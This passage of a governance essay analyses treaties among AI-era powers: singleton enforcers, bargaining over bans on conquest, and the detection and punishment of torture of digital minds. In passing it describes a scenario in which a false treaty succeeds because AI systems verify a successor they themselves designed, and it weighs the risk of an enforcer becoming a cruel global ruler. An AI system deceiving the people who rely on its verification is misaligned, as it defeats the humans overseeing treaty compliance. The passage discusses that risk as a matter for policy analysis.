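An enforcer that could overrule every power would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, even if it almost never acted. Its defenders can accept this and reply that the danger of a singleton comes from what it is allowed to decide. An enforcer that could not raise taxes, move borders or add to its list of bans would have far less to decide than a world government. However, it would still have to interpret the list. If it alone decided what counts as torture, and nobody could resist it, it would have more power than someone reading the list would expect.

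The powers could avoid a singleton by keeping the enforcer weak enough for them to resist together. If the enforcer has 31 units of strength and three powers have 23 each, it can defeat any one of them, but any two can stop it. However, two powers that want to torture can also protect each other from the enforcer. The design works badly when the powers are very unequal. If they have 40, 10 and 9 units, the enforcer would need at least 41 to defeat the largest, and the two small powers could not stop it without the largest one's help.

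A stronger enforcer could do more good, but also more harm if it failed. Suppose a perfect ban carries some chance that the enforcer becomes a cruel ruler of the whole world. In the example of ten powers, the ban is worth having if that chance is below about 5% when *k* is 1, or about 9% when *k* is 9. The limit never exceeds 10%, the share that the cruel power already holds.

Nobody today could show that a superintelligent enforcer met that standard. The false treaty in *AI 2027* succeeds because people rely on AI systems to verify a successor that those systems designed. Even the AI systems in the 2026 scenario aren't entirely sure they have given their enforcer the right goals. This is a strong reason to begin with inspectors and limits on computing power, because the powers can withdraw from these arrangements if they go wrong. It is also a strong reason to wait until people can check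 an enforcer's goals themselves before creating one that no one could resist.

### Whether the strongest would sign

A power that expects to win everything gives up a lot by agreeing to a ban on conquest. In Forethought's model, the winner of a race for domination controls 10,000 units of resources, the loser controls 1, and each tenfold increase is worth the same to a power. Going from 1,000 units to 10,000 is therefore worth no more than going from 1 to 10, so a power with an even chance of winning would accept just 100 guaranteed units instead of racing.

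The table shows the smallest share that the stronger side would accept. The last column applies the same odds to a power that values every unit equally:

| Chance of winning everything | Smallest acceptable share in Forethought's model | Smallest acceptable share if every unit is worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 90% |
| 99% | 91% | 99% |

In the middle column there is always some deal that both sides prefer, and an even split suits them both as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance. They can also reach a deal when both are somewhat overconfident. If each side thinks its own chance is 90%, each needs only 40%, so they can still agree, but if each thinks its chance is 95%, each demands 63% and no deal is possible.

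Powers that want as much as possible of everything are the hardest to satisfy. Two of them would gain nothing from a deal except avoiding the losses of a war. If only one power is like this and both are equally likely to win a war, a deal is possible, but the greedy power gets at least half and the easily satisfied one could end up with little more than 1%.

Forethought argues that both sides should sign early. Suppose the odds are even today but will be 90 to 10 next year, in favour of one side or the other. After each side gets its minimum, 98% of the total resources are left over now, but only 60% would be left over next year. The side that is ahead may want to hold out for a better share, but its rival can offer it more for signing now. In 2005, Bostrom made the related point that a singleton created before anyone gains a decisive advantage could share the benefits more fairly than one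 created by the winner.

Governments often delay agreeing on shared limits. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the United States has five times as much computing power as China at the end of 2027, and China wants a mutual slowdown. The technology to verify a deal exists, but neither government fully trusts it or wants to look weak, and the talks fail. Before the actual US-China dialogue on AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, warned that nobody should expect a treaty. The dialogue led to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a plan for further talks. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations were both founded after world wars, but a war between AI powers might leave nobody to negotiate with.

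A leader may also see more than one route to dominance. Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter asks whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead in industry on Earth. If each country believed its own advantage was decisive, both could refuse a deal out of overconfidence.

The strongest power has less reason to refuse the other rules. A power that doesn't want to torture anyone gives up nothing by accepting a ban on torture, and a ban on ruinous weapons protects the strong as well as the weak. The powers could therefore sign those two bans first and argue about shares later, but they would still lack the strongest power's promise not to conquer anyone.

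### Whether a cruel power would accept a ban

An indifferent power that mistreats its digital workers to save money would probably agree to stop for little in return. A power that wants suffering for its own sake would lose something it values by stopping, and compensating it for that loss would encourage others to threaten torture in the hope of getting compensation too.

Protection from conquest is a better incentive to join the treaty. Suppose a cruel power holds 10 units, values its freedom to torture at 2, and has a 30% chance of losing everything to a rival if it stays out. Joining saves it 3 units on average and takes away 2, so it signs. Every member gets the same protection, so none can gain more by pretending to be crueller. But protection is worth less to a power that can defend itself well. If the cruel power's chance of defeat is 10%, joining saves it only 1 unit on average,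 so it refuses.

Ramsahoye thinks even cultures that want to convert the whole world might settle for a secure region of their own, since that is better than nothing. But he recognises that they might be lying, and he doubts that other powers could contain them if aggressive ideas spread more easily than defences against them. In that case, he thinks the other powers would have to exclude such cultures or even eliminate them, though the decent powers would then be waging the wars of conquest they had banned.

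In the 2026 scenario, the two ruthless systems get 75% of space because their opponent cares more about the victims of a war. The same could happen in real negotiations if the powers set shares under threat of atrocity. They would do better to base shares on something a threat cannot change, such as population or output in the year before talks began, although the strongest might not accept that. A fanatic who considers torture a sacred duty might refuse any ordinary payment to give it up, and the others would then have to rely on sanctions or deterrence.

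### Whether early rules would freeze moral mistakes

Powers that sign an agreement early know less about what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost at once for very little. Forethought uses this example to warn about individuals, but a government could also give away distant galaxies before it understood what they were worth.

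One remedy is a treaty that covers only the next 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth. But the powers might race to be strongest when a treaty expires, and the weaker side would then lose most of what it gained by signing early. Forethought also suggests letting a later AI model cancel deals that were unwise given what people knew at the time, and capping the share of their future resources that people can sign away, perhaps at 10%.

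A mistaken ban is usually easier to correct than a mistaken transfer. If the powers ban something harmless, they lose its benefits until they lift the ban, but if they fail to ban a kind of torture, they can't later undo the harm to its victims. So it makes sense to adopt a cautious ban on torture early and to delay permanent decisions about who owns the galaxy.

Much then depends on how the powers can change the list. Suppose each of ten powers has an independent 90% chance of supporting a good amendment and a 30% chance of supporting a bad one. If all ten must agree, good amendments pass only 35% of the time. If eight are enough, good ones pass 93% of the time and bad ones pass about one time in 600. Unanimity would also let a cruel power block protection for kinds of mind that nobody had thought of when the treaty was written. But an eight-vote rule is much less safe when most of the powers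 share a mistake, as governments did about slavery in 1700.

### Three powers and a ban on torture

Suppose the three powers in the earlier example, A, B and C, which hold 40, 35 and 25 of the world's 100 units of resources, sign a ban on torture. Some years later, C builds a secret data centre under a mountain and uses it to punish digital copies of its enemies.

C first argues that the copies feel nothing. Unless the treaty already specifies which digital minds it protects, A and B will have to settle a dispute about consciousness during a crisis. They could have avoided this by agreeing on a test and protecting every mind that passed it, even if some signatories thought the test was too generous.

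They also have to find the data centre. At the earlier figure of 20 watts per mind, a one-gigawatt site could run 50 million minds. The 5% limit on undeclared computing in the 2026 scenario might stop anyone from training a dangerous AI system, but it would leave enough computing for an enormous number of victims. The penalty therefore has to deter C from using even a small hidden site. If C values the torture at 1 unit a year and has a 20% chance of being caught each year, a penalty of more than 5 units should be enough. At 2%, the penalty would have to exceed 50 units, twice everything C owns, so better detection would do far more to deter C than harsher punishment.

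Suppose A's satellites detect waste heat from the mountain and A asks for an inspection. If inspections needed a council's unanimous approval, as in MIRI's draft, and C had a seat, it could block this one, so the accused must not have a vote. If C objects that the site holds military secrets, the three could send in an AI inspector that they had all examined. It would report only whether it had found torture, then erase what it had seen.

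The inspector finds the captives. If an agreed enforcer controls the site's chips, it can halt the program within seconds, without an invasion. If C made its own chips, A and B must choose between sanctions, sabotage and war. C may threaten to hurt the captives more unless A and B back down. This breaks the rule against threats, and A and B will have to refuse if they want to discourage future threats, even though the captives may suffer for it.

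A and B must also agree on what to do with the penalty. If C forfeits 10 units and A takes them all, A will hold exactly half of the world's resources, and one more unit would let it conquer both others. B would be foolish to help enforce the ban on those terms. Dividing the 10 units equally would leave A with 45, B with 40 and C with 15. Putting them in a fund for the freed captives that neither A nor B controlled would be safer still, and would give A and B less reason to invent accusations.

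If C has nuclear weapons that the others cannot destroy, A and B may stop at sanctions. They can refuse to sell C chips and energy, which limits how many minds it can run but does not end the torture. They would have had a better chance of preventing it if they had required inspections in exchange for advanced chips while C still depended on buying them.

The same rules could bind A, the strongest of the three, because B and C together hold 60 units against its 40. If A grew to 60 units, B and C could no longer punish it, and the ban would bind A only as long as A chose to obey.
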